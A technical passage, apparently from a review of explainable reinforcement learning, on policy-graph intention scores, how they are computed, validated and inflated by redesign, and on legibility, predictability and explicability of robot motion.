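The group uses the area under the curve as a single measure of how explainable the agent is. With interpretability on the horizontal axis and the curve extended horizontally to the left edge, the robot's area is 0.73 if the points are joined by straight lines and 0.66 if the curve drops in steps, so areas are comparable only if researchers drew the curves the same way. The area also can't exceed the highest interpretability on the curve. A small area could mean that the agent is erratic, or that it spends most of its time on something the observer didn't think to list. Because the area covers all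 thresholds, one graph may score higher than another even if it is better only at thresholds the user would never choose.

### Asking what, why and how

The intention values also let the observer put questions to the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues wrote procedures for three of them.

The answer to **"What do you intend to do in state s?"** lists every desire with an intention value of at least C. At C = 0.5, the vacuum with a low battery intends to recharge (0.72), and the list for the vacuum that is still cleaning is empty.

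In the researchers' example from Overcooked, the human-collaborating agent stands in front of a finished pot of soup with a dish in its hands, in the cramped kitchen called Simple. The intention value for serving the soup is only 0.505, although most people would say the agent is about to serve it. The researchers traced this to the partner, which is standing near the dishes and often picks one up. A partner stuck with a dish it can't use stops cooking, so the agent often gives up on serving and leaves the soup to the partner.

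**"Why do you take action a in state s?"** If the observer can attribute no intention in that state, the procedure treats the action as unintentional. Otherwise, it calculates how much the action is expected to raise each attributed intention:

Gain = Σ P(s'|a,s) × I_d(s') − I_d(s), summed over the possible next states s'

When the cook is in front of the pot, interacting with it raises the intention to serve by 0.08. If the expected gain isn't positive, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. The procedure then reports how likely the intention value is to rise and by how much.

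These answers can be very weak. In another state in the same kitchen, the intention to serve is 0.82. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that the agent interacts because doing so has a 0.99 probability of raising the intention by 0.01. If the value of 0.82 came from 100 independent observations, its standard error would be about 0.04, four times the gain that is supposed to explain the action. The formula also counts an unchanged intention value as a rise, so some of the 0.99 may involve no gain.

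An action can be important even if its gain is small, because the intention value already takes into account what the agent usually does. If the vacuum with a low battery always drives towards its charger, its expected value after doing so is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, the same as before, so the gain is zero. Only the gamble rule produces an answer, which is a 0.8 chance of a rise of 0.18. In any state outside S_d, the gains of the different actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them, always cancel out. The more consistently an agent pursues a goal, the less its usual action seems to contribute to it.

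The observer can get round this by asking about two actions and comparing the answers. Montese and colleagues did so for a car that braked during a lane change. Braking had a 0.2 chance of raising one of its intentions by 0.008, while accelerating to the right had a 0.2 chance of raising another by 0.411. They suspected that the car was braking for a reason missing from their list, such as avoiding an obstacle. But this comparison works only if the agent has sometimes taken the other action in that state.

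The formula also needs an exception for fulfilment. When the robot docks and the run ends, the next intention value is zero, so docking appears to reduce the intention to recharge by 0.9. Setting the value to 1 at fulfilment would instead give docking a gain of 0.1.

To answer "How do you plan to fulfil the desire from state s?", one procedure repeatedly moves to the possible next state with the highest intention value until it reaches a state in S_d, where the desire can be fulfilled, and then adds the fulfilling action. From the pot, the cook's plan is to interact (take the soup), go right and then down (carry it to the service tile), and interact again (deliver it). The answer lists only the facts that change at each step, such as "holding a dish" becoming "holding soup".

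This plan is optimistic, because it has an intention value of 0.82 after the first step, while the average would be 0.505 + 0.08, or about 0.59. It also relies on events outside the agent's control. While the cook walks down, the pot goes from empty to partly filled, presumably because the partner has put an onion in it.

A second procedure allows for setbacks by sampling next states according to their probabilities. It records a success when the agent reaches a state in S_d and a failure when the intention value drops below C. But reaching a state in S_d doesn't guarantee fulfilment. From the low-battery state, 80% of the vacuum's simulated paths would count as successes, although it docks in only 72% of cases.

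None of these procedures explains why the agent has the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give that question lower priority because the person who asks it also proposed the desire and presumably knows why it makes sense.

### Checking reliability on new runs

Reliability is an average of values that are all at least C, so it can never fall below C. At C = 0.5, a score of 0.6 is therefore close to the worst possible. Even a random agent can score well. In Simple, a random cook had high reliability, but only in states that came up less than 0.1% of the time, where random button presses were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. A wrong hypothesis about an agent's goal will usually show up as low interpretability, so the reliability score means little without the interpretability score.

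Reliability is also calculated from the same graph that the observer uses to attribute intentions, so it averages the predicted chances that intentions will be fulfilled without checking them against outcomes. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day has an average forecast of 80% whether or not it rains, and testing her accuracy requires counting how often it does.

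States with few observations can bias the score upwards, even though the graph's probabilities come from real observations. Suppose the robot has visited a state twice and docked both times. Its intention value there is 1, although a robot with only an even chance of docking would dock both times in one case out of four. If it had failed both times, the value would be zero and the threshold would exclude the state, so chance failures like this don't offset chance successes in the score. A discretiser that breaks the Markov property can introduce other errors.

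An observer can test all of this by recording new runs that were not used to build the graph. Each time the robot enters a state with an attributed intention, the observer notes whether the robot later fulfils the desire. If the graph is right, about 72 in 100 new low-battery episodes should end in docking. It would be best to report results separately for high and low intention values, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average.

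New runs can also reach states that aren't in the graph. In one run in Random 0, the divided kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues saw the human-collaborating agent carry soup up to the service tile but not deliver it. An onion lay on the counter in front of it, a situation that had never occurred in the 1,500 games used to build the graph. The agent spent the rest of the game turning back and forth and trying to interact with the onion.

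*Policy Graphs in Action* also describes validating explanations by letting a copy of the agent act from the graph. This check is less specific, because the copy could do well overall even if the intention values for one desire were wrong.

### The hidden time limit

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires that they expect the agent to fulfil "soon", but their formula for the intention value has no time limit. In many environments this would make the exact value useless. If a graph has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it sometimes fulfils the desire, then given unlimited time it will fulfil the desire with probability 1 from every state. A vacuum that alternates between cleaning and recharging for years would always "intend" to recharge, even just after leaving the charger with a full battery.

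Both scores would then be 1 at every threshold for every desire the agent ever fulfils. The "why" and "how" questions would also stop working, because no action could raise an intention value that was already 1. Every "why" would have a gain of zero, and the "how" procedure could not rank one next state above another.

In practice, the cutoff prevents this by discarding long and unlikely paths. It acts as a time limit that the observer hasn't chosen. Suppose a robot on standby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving to its charger at each step and otherwise stays put. Once there, it docks with probability 0.9, so the true intention value on standby is 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.0001, the algorithm gives 0.80. If the chance of setting off were 1 in 10,000 per step, the first addition would be 0.00009, which is below the cutoff, so the algorithm would give zero.

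The limit is also shorter for less predictable agents. With a total entropy of 2 bits per step, a typical path's probability falls by a factor of about four at each step, so after seven steps it is about 1 in 16,000, below the usual cutoff. The human-collaborating agent in Simple has a total entropy of 1.98 bits with the basic discretiser, which suggests a limit of roughly seven steps in games that last up to 400. The real limit is probably somewhat longer, because the algorithm combines actions that lead to the same state and the likeliest paths stay above the cutoff for longer than typical ones. A cook that serves one soup usually makes another, so the value of 0.505 for serving presumably reflects the chance of serving soon.

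A more detailed discretiser can lower the values too. If it split the vacuum's state at the charger into 10,000 equally likely versions, each would pass only 0.00008 × 0.9 = 0.000072 back to the low-battery state. The algorithm would discard all these contributions because they fall below its cutoff, and the intention value would drop from 0.72 to zero even though the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. Differences in scores between discretisers may therefore be due to the cutoff.

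Researchers who verify probabilistic systems have faced the same problem. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions (2023)* explains that repeated calculations of this kind approach the true probability from below, and that for a long time there was no guaranteed way to tell when software should stop. *Sound Value Iteration (2018)* describes software that also calculates an upper bound and stops when the two bounds are close enough.

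That would make the values accurate, but the accurate value is 1 for an agent that repeats its tasks forever, so an explicit time limit would be more useful. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games (2025)* splits the probability of reaching a goal into the chance of getting there within k steps and the chance of taking longer. The chance of getting there within k steps could replace the intention value. An owner could also more easily check a statement such as "There is a 72% chance that it will dock within 50 steps."

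### Intention or circumstance

Montese (2026) acknowledges in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the intention value mixes how strongly the agent favours a goal with how easy the goal is to reach. A high value may therefore reflect the agent's surroundings more than the agent itself. She is working on a companion measure, *potential intention*, which is the highest intention value the agent could attain if it chose every action with that goal in mind.

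Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already proposed a measure that separates the two. They compare the agent's chance of reaching an outcome, P_agent, with the chances under the best and worst possible policies, P_max and P_min:

Scope of agency = P_max − P_min

Intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

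Suppose the vacuum has a 0.72 chance of recharging from the low-battery state in each of two homes, so its intention value is 0.72 in both. In an open-plan flat, the best policy might achieve 0.75 and the worst zero. The scope of agency is then 0.75 and the intention-quotient is 0.96, which is good evidence that the vacuum is heading for the charger on purpose. In a narrow corridor that funnels the vacuum towards the charger, the best policy might achieve 0.75 and the worst 0.70, so the scope is only 0.05 and the quotient is 0.40.

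When the scope of agency is too small or the quotient is neither high nor low, Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence either way and examine similar scenarios, such as one in which a car was driving more slowly. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI (2025)* restates the measure, treats it as evidence for an inquiry into harm, and leaves others to decide who is responsible.

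The disadvantage is that the method requires the agent's policy and a model of the environment that covers actions the agent never took. An auditor with only a log of the robot's behaviour can calculate an intention value but usually can't tell how much better or worse another policy would have done.

### Interpretability without people

Calculating the interpretability score involves no human participants, and renaming the desire to recharge "goal 17" would not change the score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues left human studies outside the scope of their work, and Montese and colleagues list a user study as future work.

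Both scores can also be high for goals that explain very little. An observer could define a desire to drive forward, with S_d containing every state. A vacuum drives forward most of the time, so both scores would be close to 1. But an owner who asked why the robot had left the living room would learn only that it intended to drive forward. By Grice's maxims, this explanation is clear and true but not informative. The observer therefore has to judge whether a desire is worth attributing before calculating how often it comes true.

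## Results in a cooking game and how the scores guide redesign

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried out the two scores on the cooks in Overcooked-AI, using the graphs they had made from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each. They put themselves in the place of a user watching the cooks and guessed three kinds of desire:

- *Start cooking*: put an onion into an empty pot.
- *Cook*: put an onion into a pot that already has some.
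- *Serve*: deliver soup at the service tile.

In each case the fulfilling action is "interact", and S_d contains the states in which the cook holds the right item and faces the right tile. Kitchens with two pots have separate cooking desires for each pot, for five desires in all. The researchers distinguished starting a pot from topping one up because topping up is usually the better move. A full pot cooks by itself for 20 steps while the cook fills the other one.

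### The same algorithm in two kitchens

These are some of the combined scores for all the desires, with the basic discretiser (D1) and a commitment threshold of 0.5:

| Kitchen | Agent | Interpretability | Reliability | Reward of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 0 | PPO cook on the right | 77% | 91% | 395.01 |
| Random 0 | PPO cook on the left | 0% | undefined | 395.01 |
| Simple | PPO cook that serves | about 15% | very high | 387.87 |
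| Simple | Random agent | under 0.1% | high | 21.55 |

In a full game in Random 0, the observer could name a goal for the right-hand cook at about 308 of the 400 steps. In Simple, the same algorithm, PPO, produced a pair that earns almost as much, but the observer could name a goal for the serving cook at only about 60 steps. The two cooks have different jobs. In Random 0, only the right-hand cook can reach the pots and the service tile, so it does everything on the list of desires. Simple is so cramped that the agents divided the work, with one cooking and the other serving. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the server as apparently idle most of the time. It may have had other goals for part of that time, such as fetching a dish, which they mention as a possible desire but did not test.

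The left-hand cook in Random 0 scores zero because it cannot fulfil any of the desires on the list, although its partner depends on the items it passes over the counter. The researchers suggest adding desires to put an onion or a plate on the counter. That would probably also require a new discretiser, because none of the four has a predicate for whether the cook is facing free counter space.

A score of zero can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In Unident_s, the human-collaborating agent failed to learn its job and was never in a state where it could fulfil any of the desires. The score alone would not distinguish this agent from the useful left-hand cook in Random 0.

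A bad partner can also lower an agent's interpretability score. In Random 0, the human-collaborating agent has the same job as the right-hand PPO cook but is much less interpretable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that it spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The potential intention that Montese is developing should help identify such cases, because a cook without onions would have a low potential intention to cook, while a cook that ignored the onions in front of it would have a high one.

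The trade-off curves and the reward test sometimes rank the discretisers differently. For the human-collaborating agent in Simple, D1 and D2 have the best curves, although the copy that acted from D4 earned the most. In Random 0, the four discretisers have nearly the same curves, even though the copies that acted from D1 and D2 never scored. One possible reason is that an intention value is an average over all the situations grouped into one simplified state. The average can be right even if a copy acting on that simplified state gets stuck. Good intention scores therefore don't show that a graph could replace the agent.

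### A random cook as a baseline

The random agent has no goals, yet its reliability is high. Suppose it has wandered up to the service tile with a bowl of soup. At each step it has a one in six chance of interacting, which delivers the soup. Two of its other actions, staying put and walking into the tile, leave it where it is. The remaining three turn it or move it away, and suppose that it then has a 40% chance of coming back and delivering. Its intention value, p, satisfies:

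p = 1/6 + (2/6) × p + (3/6) × 0.4

The solution is p = 0.55, so at C = 0.5 an observer would say that the random cook intends to serve soup. The threshold excludes the many states from which the cook would probably never deliver anything, so only favourable states like this one count towards its reliability.

Such positions make up 0.1% of at most 600,000 steps in the 1,500 games. That is at most 600 steps, or fewer than one every two games on average, so an observer has to read the two scores together.

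Multiplying the two scores gives the share of all steps at which the observer can name a goal that the agent then fulfils. This is about 70% for the right-hand PPO cook in Random 0, at most 15% for the server in Simple and less than 0.1% for the random agent. The product does not show whether a low result comes from few explanations or from many wrong ones. An owner would want to know which, because a robot that often gives no explanation is less dangerous than one that often gives a false one.

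### The revision loop

The scores show how much of an agent's behaviour the desires explain. To find out what is wrong with the rest, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose looking at individual runs:

1. Record a run and convert each raw state to a simplified one.
2. Look up the intention value of every desire at each step, and plot the values over time. Mark the steps at which the agent fulfils a desire.
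3. Find the *unintentional regions*, long stretches in which no intention value reaches the commitment threshold.
4. Find the *unfulfilled regions*, in which a value reaches the threshold but then drops below it, or stays high for a long time without the agent fulfilling the desire.
5. Work out the cause, change the desires, the discretiser or the agent, and calculate the scores again.

The fifth step requires human judgement, since the same pattern can have several causes:

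| Region | Possible cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | The agent has a goal that isn't on the list | Add a desire |
| Unintentional | The discretiser makes so many distinctions that intention values are low | Simplify the discretiser |
| Unintentional | The agent can't do anything useful at the moment | Look for the obstacle |
| Unfulfilled | The agent gave priority to another goal | Record which goal comes first |
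| Unfulfilled | One simplified state covers two different situations | Add a predicate |
| Either | The agent is behaving irrationally | Correct the agent |

In their study of recorded driving, Montese and colleagues found a likely case of one state covering two situations. When they attributed to the car an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, it failed to slow down or stop 16.4% of the time. They suggested that some of these pedestrians were outside the car's lane, or were construction workers or police officers directing traffic. Their discretiser records only whether there is a pedestrian ahead, so they proposed giving that predicate more values. The data can also be at fault, and they traced one odd result to an error in a map.

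An observer who can't record new runs can simulate them by sampling from the graph. This is a weaker check because a simulated run can only visit states already in the graph. It would not have revealed the most interesting failure in the researchers' example.

### One game in Random 0

That example is a single game played by the human-collaborating agent in Random 0. Its plot has five lines, one for serving and two for each pot, and contains two unfulfilled regions and one unintentional region.

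Between steps 40 and 70, the agent has an onion, and its intention values for cooking in each of the two pots are high. It eventually chooses one pot, which leaves the other intention unfulfilled. The two plans differ only in whether the agent goes up or right just before it interacts with the pot. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded that the agent was choosing at random, and recommended that it give priority to one pot. If the agent fills one empty pot at a time, the first is full after the third onion, rather than the fifth if it alternates, and can cook while the agent fetches the other three.

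Without changing the agent, the observer could also remove this region by replacing the two desires with a single desire to put an onion in either pot. That would be reasonable for a user who only wants to know what the agent will do next. But it would hide the inefficiency that the researchers discovered, so the best list of desires depends on what the explanation is for.

From step 200 to step 280, the agent has no attributed intention. Both pots contain finished soup, so the only useful thing it can do is serve, which requires a plate. For a long time, its partner keeps putting onions on the counter instead of passing one. The partner's behavior needs correcting, not the list of desires. Adding a desire such as "wander about" would raise the interpretability score but obscure the problem.

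After step 300, the agent holds soup next to the service tile but never delivers it. This is the failure described earlier, in which an onion on the counter distracts the agent. The graph has no intention value for this situation, so the researchers plotted these steps below zero to mark them as unseen. If they had substituted the most similar known state, the plot might have shown a strong intention to serve for the rest of the game.

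The researchers suspect that the agent learned in training to keep the counter clear of onions, because its partner can't pass a plate over a full counter. It had never had to do this while holding soup. If they are right, the partner's behaviour caused both failures, since the onions it piled up while the agent waited for a plate later distracted the agent from serving. They suggest training the agent further on such cases. Their account of this one game is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the onion to see whether the agent would serve. They also don't report new scores for a corrected agent or a longer list of desires, so the example shows how the loop finds problems but not how much it improves the explanations.

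### How redesign can inflate the scores

Each time a designer uses the scores to guide a redesign, the scores become weaker evidence that the explanations are good. For example, adding a desire can never lower the overall interpretability score, because Any takes the highest intention value among the listed desires.

With only safe desires, such as keeping to a lane, Montese and colleagues' driving study could attribute an intention to the car 75.4% of the time, with a reliability of 91.6%. With only unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign, it could do so 6.2% of the time. Combining the two lists raised interpretability to only 75.7%, so when the car had an unsafe intention, it nearly always had a safe one too. Reliability rose slightly, to 92.0%, because Any takes the higher value wherever two desires overlap.

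An empty desire, like the vacuum's desire to drive forward, would raise the score much more. If the list of desires for Overcooked included "move left" in any state, and the cutoff were small enough, both scores would be almost perfect even for the random cook, because it is bound to move left eventually.

Changing the discretiser can have an even stronger effect. If a designer adds the game number and step number to every state, the graph only copies the log. The intention value for serving is then 1 at every step up to the last delivery of the game, and 0 after that. A cook that makes its last delivery at step 390 of 400 would get 97.5% interpretability and 100% reliability. A random cook that happened to deliver one soup at step 350 would get 87.5% and 100%. But the graph would be useless for explaining game 1,501, because every state in that game would be new.

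A designer who keeps adding predicates and checking the scores may gradually move towards such a discretiser without intending to. Chance can also inflate the scores. Suppose a designer tries 20 discretisers that all have a true reliability of 80%, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the designer will probably report that one. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because discretisers tested on the same log share many errors.

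Designers should still fix a bad explanation. If the server in Simple really is fetching a dish, adding that desire improves the explanation and should raise the score, but adding a useless desire would raise it too.

### Held-out runs, fixed desires and baselines

The best protection is to set aside some runs until the redesign is finished. A designer with 1,500 games could build the graphs from 900, use 300 to compare discretisers and lists of desires, and calculate the final scores on the last 300. The designer should divide the data by game, because neighbouring steps of one game are too similar to serve as independent tests. On the final games, the designer should check whether the agent fulfils each attributed intention and count any state that isn't in the graph as unexplained. The graph with numbered steps would then have an interpretability of zero.

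The designer should also write down the desires, the commitment threshold and the cutoff before looking at the final games. If those games suggest another desire, testing it fairly requires new games.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did some of this. They report results for all four discretisers, not just the best one, and they appear to have kept their first list of desires. However, they write that they added no more because these were enough for good interpretability, so the score had some influence on the list. They did not set aside any games for the final scores, although the example of the onion on the counter shows that new games can reach states missing from the graph.

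Montese and colleagues tried several discretisers and say they optimised the one they chose for the metrics they present. They report neither a test on held-out scenes nor a random baseline. Their 830 scenes of about 40 frames each give roughly 33,000 frames, while their eleven predicates allow 122,880 combinations. Many of these are impossible or very rare, but there is clearly room for overfitting. The 75.7% and 92.0% are best read as describing those scenes, and they may be too high for new ones.

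A third safeguard is comparison with a random agent, which the Overcooked study included in every kitchen. The area under the random agent's trade-off curve was always very low, which suggests that the study's desires are not empty in the way that "move left" is. Making the same comparison for each desire separately would be useful, because a desire that explains a random agent as well as a trained one reveals little about what the trained agent has learned.

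But a random agent rarely stands near the service tile with soup, so its overall scores don't show how easy it is to serve from there. A stricter test would let the trained agent play until it reaches that position with soup, then hand control to the random agent. If the random agent delivered the soup nearly as often, the trained agent's high intention value would mostly reflect its position. This test requires a copy of the environment, which an auditor with only a log wouldn't have.

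*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) developed a more systematic version of this idea for agents that must satisfy a formal specification. In one example, an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and if it visits a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other satisfies the rule by avoiding "act", so it never has to visit "reset". Agents following either route would have a perfect success rate.

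To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether the run would still satisfy the specification if "reset" were impossible to reach. If so, the rule played no part in the agent's success. The *vacuity* of the rule is the share of successful runs where this is true, so it is 0 for an agent that takes the first route and 1 for an agent that takes the second. The *environmental floor* is the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently successful policy could have. Here the floor is 0 because the first route exists, so the environment didn't force the second agent to bypass the rule. If the floor were 1, every sufficiently successful agent would have had to bypass it.

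For intention scores, the scope of agency already shows whether almost any policy would have reached the charger in the robot's surroundings. Vacuity suggests also checking how often the stated condition occurred, since "The robot intends to recharge when its battery is low" is weakly supported if the battery was hardly ever low in the log. Bacchiani's floor is a stronger baseline than one random agent because it considers all policies, but it also requires a model of the environment, and the examples are small enough for exact calculation.

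### Choosing predicates and goals automatically

In the policy-graph studies, people wrote the predicates and the desires by hand. Several groups have recently automated parts of this work, mostly for purposes other than explaining intentions.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large bank of yes-or-no predicates, which people or a language model can supply, and let an algorithm choose at most k of them. A predicate is worth keeping if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. For a robot vacuum, "battery low" would probably survive and "carpet is blue" would not. The algorithm measures how different two states are by the largest gap between their action values:

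D(s, s') = max over a of |Q(s,a) − Q(s',a)|

Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The algorithm searches for the k predicates that best give different descriptions to states with a large D between them. If ε is the largest D between any two states that share a description, an agent that sees only the descriptions loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in expected reward compared with the best policy.

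This guarantee is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, but if the agent can earn at most 1 per step, its total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The experimental results are more encouraging. The algorithm recovered sets of predicates that people had chosen by hand, and its choices performed at least as well on standard benchmarks and in healthcare environments.

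Another advantage of the method for explanations is that it chooses predicates by their effect on reward, without using interpretability or reliability, so those scores remain a more independent check. However, it requires estimates of Q, which an outside auditor rarely has. It could also discard facts that a user needs. If two pots are equally good places for an onion, the difference between them has no effect on reward, but it still matters to someone who wants to know where the cook is going.

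*ExoPredicator* (2025) describes a robot planning system in which a language model reads successful and failed runs, proposes new predicates and writes them as code. The system then keeps the set of predicates that lets a planner find plans similar to the successful runs with the least computation. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for short state descriptions for a language model agent, and judges them by whether the agent still does its task well when it sees only the description. This resembles the reward test for policy graphs, except that the original agent does the acting, so a poor result can't come from an inaccurate copy of the agent.

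Other systems propose the goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model lists possible goals for an agent and estimates how likely each action would be under each goal. The system then updates the probability of every goal after each action it observes, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a cook is equally likely to be fetching a dish or an onion, and would move right 80% of the time if it wanted a dish and 20% of the time if it wanted an onion. If it moves right, the probability that it wants a dish rises to 80%. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 100%, so if the true goal is missing from the list, the Bayesian method will still favour one of the wrong ones. With a policy graph, all the intention values can stay low, so the observer can at least tell that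 something is missing. Adding "no particular goal" to the list would give the Bayesian method a similar option.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) infers a possible goal from observed behaviour by fitting a decision tree to the agent's actions and examining the conditions that led to a particular one. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, if an agent's choice depends only on whether there are unexplored rooms, and not on visible rubble, the reader can infer that it is currently exploring. A designer could use such conditions to suggest desires for an unintentional region. But the tree only approximates the agent's decisions and doesn't establish what caused them.

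Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are wary of discovering desires from statistics alone, because chance correlations can produce nonsensical explanations and users would then have to work out why the agent might have the desires found. Language models may make that easier by suggesting goals that people find natural. But they could also make chance correlations a bigger problem, since a program can try thousands of combinations of desires and predicates in the time a person tries ten, and the best score among thousands is more likely to be a fluke.

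## Measuring whether an observer can read goals and plans from behaviour alone

An agent's behaviour can make its goal clear without any explanation. If a robot vacuum turns towards its charger as soon as it leaves the living room, its owner can see where it is going. Researchers in robotics and AI planning have three main measures of how well behaviour does this. Different groups used the terms in conflicting ways until Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, sorted them out:

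- *Legibility* is how soon and how confidently an observer can work out the agent's goal.
- *Predictability* is how well an observer who knows the goal can guess the rest of the plan.
- *Explicability* is how close the plan is to what the observer expects.

All three depend on the observer's mental model of the agent, including beliefs about its goals, abilities and knowledge. Measuring legibility also requires knowing the agent's true goal, which a robot's designer can usually supply but an outside auditor often can't. Calculating an intention value requires only a hypothesis about the goal.

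### Legibility

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who expects robots to move efficiently. The observer has a list of possible goals and works out how much of a detour the robot's path would be for each one. Let extra(G) be the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way on to goal G, minus the cheapest path to G from the start. The observer's belief in G is then:

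P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−extra(G))

P(G) is the belief before the robot moved. Each unit of detour divides the belief by about 2.7, before the observer rescales all the beliefs to add up to 1. The legibility score is a weighted average of the belief in the true goal, G*:

Legibility = Σ f(t) × P(G* | path up to step t) / Σ f(t)

The weights, f(t), get smaller over time because early information is more useful, and almost any path makes the goal clear by the end.

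Suppose a vacuum could be heading for its charger, the kitchen or the bedroom. It is in fact going to the charger, and the owner's belief in that goal changes as follows on two possible paths:

| Step | Weight | Belief on path A | Belief on path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Path A scores (4 × 0.33 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.54, and path B scores 0.77. The owner is certain of the goal by the fourth step on both paths, but after one step on path A, the owner still has no idea which of the three goals is right.

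A legible path may be longer. Suppose a living room has two doors and the robot has only two possible goals, the charger and the kitchen. Through the main door, both are six steps away and the routes separate only near the end, so extra(G) is zero for both goals and the owner can't tell which one the robot is heading for. Through the side door, the charger is eight steps away and the kitchen twelve. Using the side door makes each trip to the charger two steps longer, but extra(G) is then 2 for the charger and 6 for the kitchen, so the owner's belief in the charger rises to e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−6)), or 98%.

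Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extended the weighted average to plans made of separate actions, such as picking up a block. They found that more legible plans were generally less efficient, and that their planner needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency. Legibility could also be improved much less in some planning problems than in others.

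A robot that must choose its next action immediately can't easily score whole paths. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which deals with robots that help a person to control them, scores one action at a time:

Action legibility = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

If a user who wanted the cup would make a certain movement 60% of the time, and a user who wanted the plate would make it 20% of the time, the movement's score for the cup is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative score means the movement fits another goal better. The inferred goal is the robot's best guess at what the user wants, so a high score may mean the robot is clearly reaching for the wrong thing. A clear movement can still help in that case, because the user has a chance to correct the robot.

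### Predictability and explicability

For predictability, the observer already knows the goal and tries to guess the path. Dragan's *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) defines it after the observer has seen the first t actions:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | starting state, first t actions)

The probability is the observer's, and the observer expects the robot to be approximately rational. The usual measure of explicability compares the whole plan with the best plan the observer can think of:

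Explicability = −(C_h(plan) − C_h(best plan))

C_h is the cost according to the observer's model, which may differ from the robot's. A perfectly explicable plan scores zero. If an owner knows that the vacuum is going to its charger and expects the shortest route, the route through the side door would have an explicability of −2.

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. Suppose the charger is two squares to the right of the robot and one square up. The three shortest routes are up-right-right, right-up-right and right-right-up. If the owner expects a shortest route and has no favourite, all three are perfectly explicable, but the owner has only a one in three chance of guessing in advance which one the robot will take. If the robot goes up first, only one shortest route remains, so the plan's 1-predictability is 1. If it goes right first, two remain, so the plan's 1-predictability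 is 0.5.

Behaviour can also be predictable without making sense to the observer. In a grid example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. After its first step, only one continuation is likely, so the rest is predictable. But an observer who doesn't know about the arm sees a pointless detour. A robot that maximises t-predictability may even choose an odd start on purpose, if that makes the observer more certain of what comes next.

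### Experiments with people

The formulas imply that the most legible path and the most predictable path can differ. Dragan and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 432 people, who watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects placed close together. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Each character reached fairly directly in one video and swung out to the right, away from the other object, in another.

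Some participants drew the movement they expected, watched the videos, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched their drawing. The direct movement scored 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for guessing correctly earlier. They averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated movement and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation between responses.

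HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct movement more predictable. When asked how HERB would reach for the object, five people gave five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time.

The legibility formula also sets no limit on how much a robot can exaggerate its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore capped the cost of the path. When they tested seven caps with 297 people, legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident about the robot's goal, and more often right, with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object,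 a possibility the formula doesn't include.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot, which is harder than watching a video of one. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to fetch ingredients that matched the colour. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which just reached the cup without hitting anything.

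When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. This was true of 17 of the 18 participants, and 12 preferred legible motion overall. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. It also did not make the whole task significantly faster, partly because some people guessed early but then looked back at the robot to make sure. Functional motion did far worse than the other two, but the researchers had picked the least legible path from a small set that the functional planner produced, so a typical functional path would probably have done better.

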